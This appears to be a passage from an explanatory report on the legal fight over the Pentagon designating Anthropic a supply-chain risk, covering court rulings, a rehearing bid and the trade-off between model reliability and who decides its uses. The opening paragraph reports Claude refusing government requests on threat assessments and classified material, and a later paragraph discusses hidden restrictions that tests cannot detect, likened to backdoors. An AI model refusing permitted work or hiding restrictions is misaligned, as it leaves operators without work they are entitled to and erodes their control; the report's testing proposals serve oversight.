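The department's fear had some basis in experience. The appeal record includes cases in which Claude refused government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the ruling. Anthropic built the government version to handle more of this work. According to Lin's order, a health agency using the ordinary commercial model had a similar problem, and Anthropic worked promptly to resolve it.

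Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government cannot use this law to blacklist a supplier that enforces its limits openly and honestly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth welcomed the decision as confirmation that the company was a supply-chain risk, while Anthropic noted that another court had found the parallel designation unlawful. Lin's ruling still stands, but the department can keep excluding Claude from its own work.

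On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

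### Reliability and permission

Trials could help to show whether Claude can choose targets reliably, but no error rate can settle whether Anthropic or the department should decide on Claude's uses, because that is a question about authority. Keeping or deleting the clause on autonomous warfare would not change how well the model can tell a launcher from a bus or summarise a report.

Anthropic and the department were guarding against different errors. If the model is unreliable and the supplier can't restrict it, only the department's own tests can prevent a wrong attack. If the model is reliable and the restriction stays, the force may lack a useful tool when it needs one. Anthropic's concern is therefore strongest when acting wrongly would do the most harm, while the department's is strongest when failing to act would do the most harm, such as when a missile is approaching a ship.

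The department could test each new version on 1,000 lawful tasks and accept the update only if the model refused none of them, which would support an upper limit of about 0.3% on the refusal rate. It could also keep the previous version running on its own computers, so that a change in the supplier's policy would not take effect at once. These steps would catch ordinary refusals but would not rule out a deliberately hidden restriction, for the same reason that tests can't rule out a backdoor.

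A restriction that the supplier declares is easier to plan for, because the force can buy another model for the excluded task. But the parties may still disagree about what the restriction covers, perhaps during an operation. A contract could reduce that risk by defining "autonomous" with examples and stating whose interpretation applies until they settle the disagreement.

If only the company that makes the drone's classifier can retrain it, that company could have similar power even without a usage policy. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. For the drone, that depends on whether the force has the training data, the right to use it, and an older version of the classifier that still works.
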